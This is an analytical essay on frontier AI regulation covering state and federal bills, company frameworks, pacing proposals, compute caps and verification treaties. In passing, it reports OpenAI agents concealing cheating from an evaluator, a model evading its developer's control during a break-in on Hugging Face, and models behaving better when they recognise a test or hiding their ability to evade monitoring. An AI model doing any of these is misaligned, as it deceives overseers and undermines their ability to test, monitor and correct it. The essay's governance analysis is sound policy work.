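American states started with milder rules. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce the risk of a catastrophe, defined as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, or about 18 hours of revenue for a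 company that makes $500 million a year.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but gives companies 72 hours to report an incident and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The version the legislature first passed also barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law omits this ban. Illinois's SB 315 adds the outside auditors that Bullock worries will be too lenient. California's bill was also weakened after lobbying by the technology industry, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025).

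These laws make more sense as a way to gather evidence than as a means of control. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53, warns that acting early could lock in bad rules, while waiting could leave people unprotected. SB 53 lets companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own precautions, but requires them to show their evidence so that officials can check it. Dario Amodei gives much the same reason for Anthropic's support of disclosure laws. In 2023 and 2024, he argues, nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules would probably have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks.

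The European Union asks for more in its 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code lists loss of control as one of four risks that developers of the most capable models must always assess. It defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and includes deception, self-replication and resistance to changed goals among the possible sources. Developers that sign the code agree to state in advance how much risk they will accept, test the model against that level, and not go ahead if the risk is too high. They must also give the EU's AI Office a report on the model.

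Developers can choose whether to sign the code, but it is a recognized way to comply with mandatory duties in the EU AI Act. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to the same maximum as under the Act's high-risk rules, and to require them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can therefore already reverse a release, but developers do not need its permission beforehand. The code lets each developer decide how much risk of losing control is acceptable, subject to the AI Office's view of whether that decision is adequate.

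### What disclosure leaves out

A law that requires a company to follow its own safety framework can only be as strict as the framework. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out that legislators increasingly use these documents to hold companies to account, although it is often unclear what the documents commit companies to do. A company could therefore comply fully by writing a vague framework and following it.

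Incident reporting has a similar weakness because it depends heavily on what counts as an incident. SB 53 covers some cases in which nobody gets hurt, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, but the deception must show a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happen outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents tried to conceal their cheating from an evaluator, and lawyers could argue for months about whether that met the definition. According to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), it is unclear whether any of the past year's incidents met the threshold, and much of what the public knows about them comes from companies' voluntary reports.

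The more basic gap is that an official who reads an alarming report under SB 53 can't do much about it. A company that publishes its report on time and tells the truth has complied and can release the model.

### Two companies' frameworks

In June 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published proposals for federal law eight days apart. They agree on much, including published frameworks, incident reports, whistleblower protection and outside assessment, but they disagree about who should make the final decision on releasing a model.

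OpenAI wants Congress to require that its most capable models, and those of its competitors, be evaluated before public release by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing body. Testing by CAISI is currently voluntary. The center would examine a model's capabilities and safeguards and recommend improvements, but it could not approve or block the release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish the center's findings and its own response. If the center ran out of time, for lack of staff or hardware or for any other reason, the developer could release the model without penalty.

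*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, examines OpenAI's blueprint closely and calls its plan a well-funded government testing team attached to a disclosure requirement. Khan accepts that there is a respectable liberal reason not to put a single government censor between a company and its customers. But the deadline rule makes the evaluation matter least when the testing center is busiest, which is likely to be when several companies are rushing out new models. Khan would prefer a missed deadline to trigger a limited extension.

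Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) argues that governments should eventually have a way to stop or discourage the release of a model that carries a serious risk of catastrophe. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares frontier models to cars, airplanes and drugs, which are essential to a modern economy but can kill many people if badly designed. He wants something like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with compulsory testing by a qualified third party and a government power to block or reverse a release. The testing would cover four risks: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

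The framework is less definite about the power to block than about anything else in it, and offers legislators a menu. An agency could act on any of four grounds:

- The developer has not completed and published the required reports and evaluations.
- The outside evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
- The developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards in place.

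The agency could then seek fines, stop the developer from deploying further models until it fixed the problem, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use. It could not act on its own opinion of the risk. Legislators could also make it go to court for every remedy and give developers a fast appeal. They might allow a temporary order in an emergency, which would lapse unless a judge upheld it. Amodei wants these limits partly to prevent political favoritism, a reasonable worry given his company's dispute with the Pentagon.

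### The leaked draft

In October Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had shown to members of Congress. According to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), the bill would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to suspend a model that posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion of damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Evaluators registered with the department would report such a risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. Developers could pay the evaluators, but the payment could not depend on the result. No other federal department could use the framework to suspend a model.

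This power is close to the narrowest that could be built from the options in the June framework. The framework would let an agency act because a developer had skipped a test or kept an evaluator out, but the reported trigger includes neither ground. The word "imminent" narrows it further, because a model that hides its aims well might be extremely dangerous without anyone being able to show that the harm is about to happen. The model behind the Hugging Face break-in evaded its developer's control, but the damage was so far below $1 billion that a judge would probably have had to leave it running.

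TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that a company spokesperson told reporters the draft contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on." But Amodei's essay the following month is hard to reconcile with the draft, which would override some state requirements on disclosure, incident reports and outside evaluation. Amodei now says that a federal law should mainly set a floor and leave states free to go further in most areas.

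### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei's November essay sets out five principles for legislation. Under the first three, developers would have to assess the risks of their models, outsiders would test and audit them, and embedded evaluators would work inside each developer with access close to an employee's. The other two limit the speed of development. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei presents all five as a minimum and doesn't want compliance to protect a company from being sued.

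Embedding evaluators inside AI companies is the newest of these ideas. An ordinary auditor arrives on an agreed date and mostly reads what the company has prepared. An embedded evaluator can read internal messages, watch tests as they run and ask engineers why a project is late. An evaluator who could see every team's work at OpenAI might have connected the early warning signs sooner than the company did, although even someone with that access can look in the wrong place.

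There are good precedents for embedding inspectors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations them at every nuclear power plant, and bank regulators keep examiners at the largest banks. But these inspectors work for the government, while Anthropic's first embedded evaluators came from the nonprofit METR at Anthropic's invitation, and a company can generally stop inviting evaluators. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, is cautious about new regulation and puts low odds on an AI catastrophe, but still likes the idea of giving independent evaluators real access to internal models and safety procedures.

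### California's AB 1

On December 7, 2026, Bauer-Kahan introduced the ASSURE Act (AB 1), which would move SB 53 from disclosure toward supervision. The state would assign embedded evaluators to every developer that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. A developer could no longer choose who checks it, which is the easiest rule to copy from the Gujarat pollution trial.

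Under the bill, developers would have to assess a frontier model for catastrophic risk before using it internally as well as before releasing it. They would have 24 hours to report a critical safety incident, or one hour if lives were at imminent risk. The definition of a critical safety incident would now include the past summer's losses of control. The Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain an incident or to make a company disclose information about it. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *RTFB* that the bill counts recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk, and that the state's attorney general is among its sponsors. Mowshowitz strongly supports the bill but expects its drafters to fix some technical problems.

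Other politicians have proposed emergency powers with less checking beforehand. A bipartisan bill that Representative Ted Lieu introduced in July would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators wanted a power to block unsafe models and a duty of care for AI companies, in a draft that would also override state AI laws. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a bill in 2024 that required developers to be able to shut their models down. But in the same month as Stan's report, he signed an order to advance the creation of a "kill switch," according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate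 independent oversight* (2026).

| | OpenAI, June | Anthropic, June | Leaked draft, October | AB 1, December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | CAISI | Independent evaluator; perhaps government later | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | The developer, plus evaluators the state assigns |
| Grounds for stopping a model | None | Missing or inadequate evaluation, or a finding of significant catastrophic risk | Foreseeable, imminent risk of mass casualties or over $1 billion of damage | Containing a critical safety incident |
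| Who decides | The developer | An agency, possibly through a court | A federal judge | California's Office of Emergency Services |

### Which models, and when

Most of these proposals use computing power to decide which models to cover, because a developer knows roughly how much a training run will need before it starts. A common estimate multiplies six by the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and by the tokens (pieces of text) it trains on. For a model with 200 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, that gives

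6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25

Anthropic's framework and AB 1 set the threshold at 10^25 operations, so they would cover this model if its developer were large enough. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act set it at 10^26, so they would not cover it.

A fixed compute threshold also becomes less strict as training methods improve. If their efficiency tripled each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about a ninth as many in two years, or just over 10^25. Anthropic therefore suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make more sense. But a developer would then have to test a model thoroughly to find out whether the law required testing.

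Revenue and spending thresholds are meant to exempt small companies, and spending seems the better measure. A startup with rich investors could spend billions on a dangerous model before selling anything, and a rule based only on revenue would not cover it. Anthropic's framework covers developers that pass the computing threshold and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on research.

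A check before public release would not have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face, most of which ran on a model that OpenAI never released. OpenAI's blueprint ties its compulsory evaluation to public release, although it also asks for periodic outside assessments that would cover powerful internal models. Anthropic's framework has developers consider internal use in their risk reports, but its remedies concern deployment and don't mention halting a training run. AB 1 addresses internal use most directly by requiring an assessment before a developer's own staff start using a model, though even that may be too late if the model misbehaves during training.

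### Airplanes and medicines

Regulators also oversee testing in Amodei's two main comparisons, aircraft and drugs. In the United States, a manufacturer needs an experimental certificate from the FAA before flying a prototype, and a drug company must submit its plans to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before giving a new drug to volunteers. If AI regulation followed these examples, a developer would need permission to run a risky test, and the regulator would ask what would stop the model from reaching other people's computers.

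Medicines are also a good test of OpenAI's deadline rule, because Congress once had a similar rule for drugs and abandoned it. Under a 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, thought the safety evidence was weak and kept asking for more, which restarted the clock each time. While the company waited, doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects, which affected more than 10,000 children worldwide but relatively few in the United States. In 1962 Congress ended automatic approval and required companies to show that a drug was effective as well as safe. OpenAI's blueprint would use the same default as the 1938 law, but would not give its evaluator the power to object that Kelsey used.

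Aviation is better evidence for the power to reverse a decision. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, killing 346 people, regulators grounded the model around the world, and it did not carry passengers in the United States again for about 20 months. But the FAA had certified the plane after delegating much of the work to Boeing employees, and without fully understanding the flight-control software that contributed to both crashes. A power to approve does little good if the regulator relies on the company for its information, which is a strong argument for putting outsiders inside AI companies.

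A government can order a company to stop running a model on its own servers, much as it can ground an airliner. That order won't stop other people from running copies once the company has published the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, so a government can effectively block an open model only before its release.

### Who has to prove what

In medicine and aviation, the company has to show that its product is safe enough, and if the evidence is missing or unclear, it stays off the market. Under the leaked Anthropic draft, the government has to convince a judge of an imminent danger, so the model stays available if the evidence is missing. Who has the burden of proof probably matters more than whether an agency or a judge makes the final decision.

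How strong the government's proof must be matters too. Suppose a three-month delay would cost the public $2.5 billion in lost benefits, and would remove some chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The delay is worthwhile if that chance exceeds

$2.5 billion ÷ $1 trillion = 0.25%

If a judge would block a model only when disaster was more likely than not, the government would have to allow a model with a 10% chance of causing disaster, even though the expected harm would be 40 times the cost of waiting. A judge who read "risk" to include a small chance of a huge loss could make the more sensible decision to block that model, but the word "imminent" makes that reading harder.

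Under the compromise in Anthropic's June framework, the government doesn't have to prove that a model is dangerous if it can prove that nobody checked it properly. This is useful because judges are much better at deciding whether an evaluator got the records it asked for than at estimating the chance that a model will escape.

### No agreed test for control

The most serious objection is that a regulator would have no reliable tests to use. Khan points out that there are no accepted tests for loss of control or recursive self-improvement, although OpenAI's blueprint treats both as central risks. The blueprint leaves CAISI to develop the methods later, together with the companies it will be testing. If Congress overrode state laws immediately and the tests took years to develop, neither would be in place in the meantime.

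More testing helps less than one might expect. If a model runs a million times without trying to escape, and the test runs are independent and typical of real use, testers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about three in a million, because

(1 − 0.000003)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.05

A developer that then ran the model a billion times could still see 3,000 escape attempts. The test runs may also not be typical, because some AI models can recognize a test and behave better during it.

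Supporters of blocking powers can reply that a test may be good enough to show that a model is unsafe even if it can't show that a model is safe. Nobody needs a complete theory of control to see that agents that break into another company's computers should not be running. A regulator can also examine the developer's precautions, including whether a test environment has live internet access, who reads the logs, and how quickly someone could stop a run. Lorica considers security requirements of this kind the least controversial of the current proposals and easier to enforce than broad limits on development.

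They can also point out that legal requirements sometimes improve the tests. After 1962, drug companies had to run controlled trials before selling a new drug, and these trials became far more common. But researchers already knew how to run controlled trials when Congress required them. Nobody yet knows how to show that a very capable model will remain under control, and setting a legal deadline won't necessarily help researchers find out.

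The reply therefore justifies a power to block models that fail known tests or haven't been properly tested, but it doesn't justify calling the rest safe. A government that applied the standard for medicines, by requiring developers to prove that people could control their models, might have to refuse every frontier model for years. Amodei, who thinks halting AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, would regard that as a failure of the licensing system, though some of his critics would welcome it.

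## The case for slowing or stopping development

Amodei doesn't want to halt AI, but like people who do, he worries that it may improve faster than people can check it. Evaluators need weeks to test a model, insurers need a history of claims to set a price, and legislatures can take years to pass a law. If AI outpaces these checks, people will keep finding problems in systems that developers have already replaced. On this view, none of the other mechanisms will work unless someone first limits the speed of development.

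Suppose evaluators need eight weeks to test a model properly. If a company builds a stronger model every six months, the evaluators finish about four months before the next one. If it builds one every four weeks, the company will have replaced the model twice by the time they finish their report. Hiring more evaluators would let them test several models at once, but each report would still come eight weeks after the model was built.

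Recursive self-improvement could shorten the time between new models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) cites METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Outsiders can't easily check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it might help other developers go faster.

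In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that investing in safety was no longer enough, and that companies also had to slow down so that safety work could catch up. Deliberately limiting the speed of AI progress without ending it is usually called pacing. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) compares it to flattening a curve, and he thinks a complete pause would be a blunder if development later resumed in worse conditions.

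### Why companies race

A company that believes all this might still not slow down, and a small game shows why. Companies A and B each choose whether to slow or race, and the first number in each cell is A's payoff.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows, A gets 3 by slowing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by slowing and 1 by racing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So they both race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had slowed. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

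Promises to slow don't change the result, because each company still gains by breaking its promise. A penalty of more than 1 for racing would change it, because a racer would then get less than 3 if the other company slowed and less than 0 if both raced. If inspectors caught only half the racers, the penalty would have to be more than 2.

Verification can help even without a penalty. Suppose the payoffs are monthly, the companies agree to slow for a year, and A will start racing as soon as it discovers that B is racing. If B cheats from the start and A takes *d* months to notice, B's total is

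4d + 1 × (12 − d) = 12 + 3d

B would get 36 by keeping the agreement, so B gains from cheating only if it can hide the cheating for more than eight months. Monthly inspections should be enough to prevent that. But the calculation assumes that B's head start gives it no advantage once A begins racing too. If a company could use a few months' lead to build AI that widened the lead, inspectors would have to catch cheating much sooner.

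The game also assumes that a company that races alone wins something valuable. If racing alone were worth only 2, because the winner might lose control of its own AI, each company would rather slow down as long as it trusted the other to do the same. The companies would then need reassurance about each other's plans more than punishment for racing.

Anthropic's public position fits the game fairly well. In June it supported a pause only if several leading developers in several countries agreed to stop on the same terms, according to Fortune (2026). Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* adds that Anthropic wanted a credible way for developers to show they had slowed. The article quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who doubts that the company really wants to slow down.

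The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström rejects such conditions. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he argues that a company on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its rivals do. The payoffs in the game include only the companies' own gains and losses, so a company that also considered the danger to everyone else might well choose differently.

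### The employees' letter

The mildest proposal came from employees of frontier AI companies. In July 2026, more than 1,300 of them signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI research. They asked for the ability to slow this research but did not specify when it should be slowed or by how much.

The Institute for Progress, a think tank, says the letter's request rests on three claims: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would pose serious risks, and that building the option to pace development is a good response. It notes that the letter doesn't justify any of them in detail. The request still makes sense if the claims are uncertain, because companies can't make a believable agreement to slow down until someone can check it.

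### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei's November essay proposes two legal limits on speed. Companies have used AI to help build AI for years, he notes, for instance to write code that filters training data. At the other extreme, a model might build its successor, which would build the next one, with no human involved or able to follow the process. He calls this "full" recursive self-improvement and thinks no company should do it.

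To prevent it, he suggests that a company wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models, to give people time to study the new model. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could lengthen it substantially.

Amodei's last principle is to set capability thresholds. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a developer could not train or deploy a model beyond a threshold unless its safety and security had improved to match.

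Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period as an experiment. Staff can still use a new model for safety and security work during those two weeks. The company has also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November until at least January. Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic has used the time to move staff into security and fix more than 18,000 security issues. The Straits Times attributes the choice of 14 days, rather than the recommended 60 to 90, to investor pressure to keep up in the race.

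These waits might delay superintelligence by less than one would expect. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group, to estimate the effect. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Research continues during the wait because staff keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström had calculated that six more generations of models with a 14-day wait each would add a delay of 84 days, even on the generous assumption that no progress happened during the waits.

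The AI Futures Project reached similar results. Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay would add only two or three days, since its other research continues. Both sets of estimates come from the same group's modeling, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. But they are far below the extra year or two that Amodei hoped pacing might provide.

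His thresholds could cause a longer delay if evaluators were strict. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) doubts that they would be. Without an agreed test for control, decisions would rest on contested judgments made while companies pressed to continue. Westover compares the approach to driving toward a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even if the driver knows where the edge is, the brakes may be worse than expected.

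### California's SB 27

On December 7, 2026, California state senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. It goes well beyond Amodei's waiting period by also limiting the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable.

Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill would cap the share of compute a company could spend on self-improvement and make the company wait before using a new model to train others. California's Office of Emergency Services would review both limits every quarter. Large frontier developers would also have to publish each month how they divide their compute among reducing risks, research and serving customers, and independent evaluators would verify the figures. Becker said the law would apply to the five fastest-moving companies, but didn't name them.

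The office could also require that a minimum share of compute go to reducing risks. It would have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options before imposing any of these limits, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. Mowshowitz says the bill could lead to limits on how fast capabilities advance, or even on how far.

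In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose limiting capabilities research to 15% of a company's compute from January 2027. They roughly estimate that this cap would delay a runaway acceleration of AI by a year. They think even that delay would be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the year to set up something more durable.

A percentage cap also leaves room for growth. Under a 15% cap, a company with 100,000 chips could use 15,000 of them to improve its models. If it doubled its chips the next year, it could legally use 30,000. The state would have to keep lowering the percentage to hold that number steady, which is a good reason for the quarterly reviews.

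Supporters of SB 27 see it as a response to the race between developers. In *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, White quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, who says companies neglect basic safety practices because they won't risk falling behind. Mowshowitz endorses the bill but says he would not have a year ago, when he would have worried more about clumsy or overly aggressive enforcement. He now thinks recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away. Some sympathetic people at AI companies have doubts, including an OpenAI employee known as Roon, who dislikes the idea of capping shares of compute.

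### Moratoriums and treaties

Another California bill, SB 11, would go further and impose a moratorium. *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (KTVU, 2026) said the lawmakers' package included a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill in September that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026).

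A national ban doesn't bind companies in other countries, so the strongest proposals call for a treaty. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China was still determined to race, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

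One of the agreements Lifland suggests comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. Under its 2025 proposal, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 operations and monitors those above 10^22. Countries would register even small clusters of AI chips and outlaw research that brings superintelligence closer. People could keep using existing AI systems.

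### Counting chips and inspecting data centers

Countries would trust a treaty only if they could check that others were obeying it. Chips are the easiest place to start. A handful of companies design the most advanced AI chips, and most are made in Taiwan, so inspectors could compare the number sold with the number they find. Large data centers are also hard to hide, because they use a lot of electricity and their buildings and cooling equipment show up in satellite images.

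It is much harder to tell what the chips are doing, because the same chips can run existing models for customers or train new ones. Dean and Larsen (2026) want each company to keep a database of all its computing work, recording the chips, the time, the user, the model and the purpose. Auditors would check the records and sort the work into capabilities research and everything else.

Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every limit on AI research, even one that doesn't mention compute, needs verified records of how companies allocate their compute. For example, a company could evade a 60-day waiting period by running its new model on chips it hadn't reported. Anthropic already publishes some figures of this kind. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how it divides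 its compute, how much of its research is done by AI, and how well people oversee its agents.

Dean and Larsen admit that their basic method would fail against a company trying hard to cheat. They think auditors could limit the error to about 6% with extra safeguards. If that meant 6% of a company's total compute, a company that reported 15% could be using 21%, or two fifths more than the cap allowed. That error may be acceptable for a slowdown, but a treaty that banned the work entirely would need a much smaller one.

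Anthropic has pointed to agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model for an agreement on AI. The 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union let each side inspect the other's bases and station people outside one of the other's missile plants. It worked well for years, but missiles are easier to verify than AI because they are large and have only one purpose. For AI, IFP recommends building test hardware and a fully verifiable data center, which suggests that much of the verification technology is not yet ready for use outside the laboratory.

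### Why a compute cap gets weaker

Even if everybody obeys it, a limit on the size of training runs loosens as training methods improve, just as the compute thresholds in disclosure laws do. If algorithms become six times more efficient each year, then after two years a fixed cap allows

6 × 6 = 36

times as much *effective* compute, measured by what the computing can achieve. A training run at a cap of 10^26 operations would then produce what takes 3.6 × 10^27 today. To hold effective compute constant, governments would have to lower the cap to about 2.8 × 10^24 by the end of the second year.

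This makes inspection harder too. A modern AI chip can perform about 10^15 operations per second, of which a training run might use 40%. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 29,000 chips for 100 days. After two years of sixfold annual gains, about 800 chips could do equivalent training in the same time, in a building that wouldn't stand out in satellite images.

The problem may already exist. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), an anonymous LessWrong post, backslashN points out that most of Anthropic's recent frontier models took no more than 10^26 operations to train, and many took considerably less. backslashN fears that clusters too small for a treaty to monitor could soon become dangerous. A commenter cautions that Anthropic's statement covered only most of its models, and that the strongest probably used more.

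Treaty supporters have a partial answer, because researchers need compute to test new algorithms. Limiting all research compute, as SB 27 would, should therefore also slow the gains in efficiency. A ban on certain kinds of research could slow them further, but it would be harder to enforce, because inspectors can count chips more easily than they can find out what ideas a small team is working on.

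### Measuring what models can do

An alternative is to limit capability itself. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text during its initial training. Developers would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Better algorithms reduce loss, as more compute does, so they would not weaken this limit the way they weaken a compute cap.

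Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but doesn't think it should be the only basis for a limit. His first reason is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for doing tasks well, such as solving science problems or writing code.

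*Anthropic の研究* (2026), from the Japanese site oaoage, summarizes figures in which Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index of capability. In the same figures, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than the company's o3 (about 0.876 against 0.902) but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have treated the weaker model as the more advanced one.

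Kaplan also objects that developers could change their loss figures by adjusting the training or the test format. He adds that a limit on loss might push them toward more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. He would combine measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic plans to share such data with OpenAI and others.

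A limit based on capabilities, such as the ability to evade monitoring, would probably describe the danger better than one based on compute or loss, but it would be harder to enforce. Developers can estimate compute in advance, but they can't measure a model's ability to evade monitoring until they have at least partly trained it. A model that was good at evading monitoring might also hide that ability during the test. A sensible limit would therefore require developers to start testing once training reached a certain amount of compute, and to stop training if the tests found dangerous capabilities.

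### What counts as self-improvement?

Lorica doubts that governments can ban recursive self-improvement without a clear definition of it. He asks whether the term would cover using a coding agent to improve a training pipeline, or letting the agent run experiments and select the best results. Most AI companies do things like this every day, so a broad ban would stop ordinary software work, while a narrow one might not cover the dangerous cases.

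This is a serious problem for a moratorium, but less so for a waiting period. To enforce a waiting period, an inspector would only have to find out which model the staff used and when, not whether their work was recursive. But someone would still have to decide whether a new model was "significantly" more capable, and which research was for safety. Training an agent to follow instructions more reliably, for instance, makes it both safer and more useful. Lorica accepts short delays for finishing safety tests, but is less convinced by proposals to require three to nine months of public use before a company can use a model in its own research. Public use may not reveal what the model would do with access to the company's training systems.

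### Lost benefits and rivals who continue

Slowing AI could also delay new medicines and economic growth. Amodei, who wants to slow down, writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Supporters of pacing reply that companies could use the freed computing power to serve more people with existing models. In Larsen and Dean's illustration, the share of computing power used to serve customers rises from 19% to 51%. But existing models can't provide a cure that only a stronger model could find, and patients could die waiting for it. Supporters have to argue that the reduction in risk outweighs that loss.

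Rivals abroad might simply continue. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, replies that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. If American companies spent only 15% of it on capabilities, they would still spend

9 × 0.15 = 1.35

units for every unit China has in total. This comparison adds together several American companies that compete with each other, and Parrack considers the possibility that China would pool its compute while the United States could not. Slowing down at home might also slow China somewhat. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, point out that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy and fewer new methods to steal. These are decent reasons to think the United States can afford a delay of months, but they don't show that it could safely stop for many years without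 a treaty.

### The Institute for Progress's middle position

IFP accepts that the danger could be serious but doesn't think the evidence justifies slowing down yet. It reports that Anthropic's own tests showed faster progress, while independent measurements by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. METR's later finding at Anthropic strengthens the evidence that progress is accelerating, though it concerns one company and much of the evidence is secret.

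IFP proposes an "if-then" rule. The government would first identify which kinds of automated research pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move staff and compute from that research into making AI safer or helping more people use existing systems. AI could still improve much faster than it does today.

In the meantime, IFP recommends measures that would be useful even if the danger proved small, including a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI, more openness about how far companies have automated their research, and work on verification. IFP rejects measures that would put cautious companies at a disadvantage or create an agency that officials could easily misuse.

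This is a reasonable way to act under uncertainty, and it would give people who disagree about the danger something specific to agree on. But a threshold is useful only if somebody sets it in time and notices when a company crosses it. If AI began improving as much in a week as it now does in months, a committee that met quarterly would be too slow. IFP itself lists as an open question how long policymakers would have to decide.

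## The case that competition erodes human control

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that competition among the companies and governments that use AI could erode human control, because each of them gains by relying on people a little less. This could happen without rogue agents or a sudden leap in capabilities, and with each AI system doing exactly what its owner asks. Slowing development would give people time to check each new model, but every model could pass its checks and people might still lose control.

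### Why institutions have served people

People steer their economies and governments deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think people may have more influence, though less visibly, because these systems have never been able to run without them. Companies need workers, and workers spend their wages, so companies end up making things that workers want. When the paper appeared, consumer spending made up about 70% of US GDP, and about 60% of GDP went to pay for labor.

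Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so even a dictator has to keep enough of them on his side. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of the paper's authors, told Robert Wiblin in a 2025 interview that "life can only get so bad when you're needed." Culture has been limited in a similar way, because an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. Such an ideology could last much longer if AI systems spread it.

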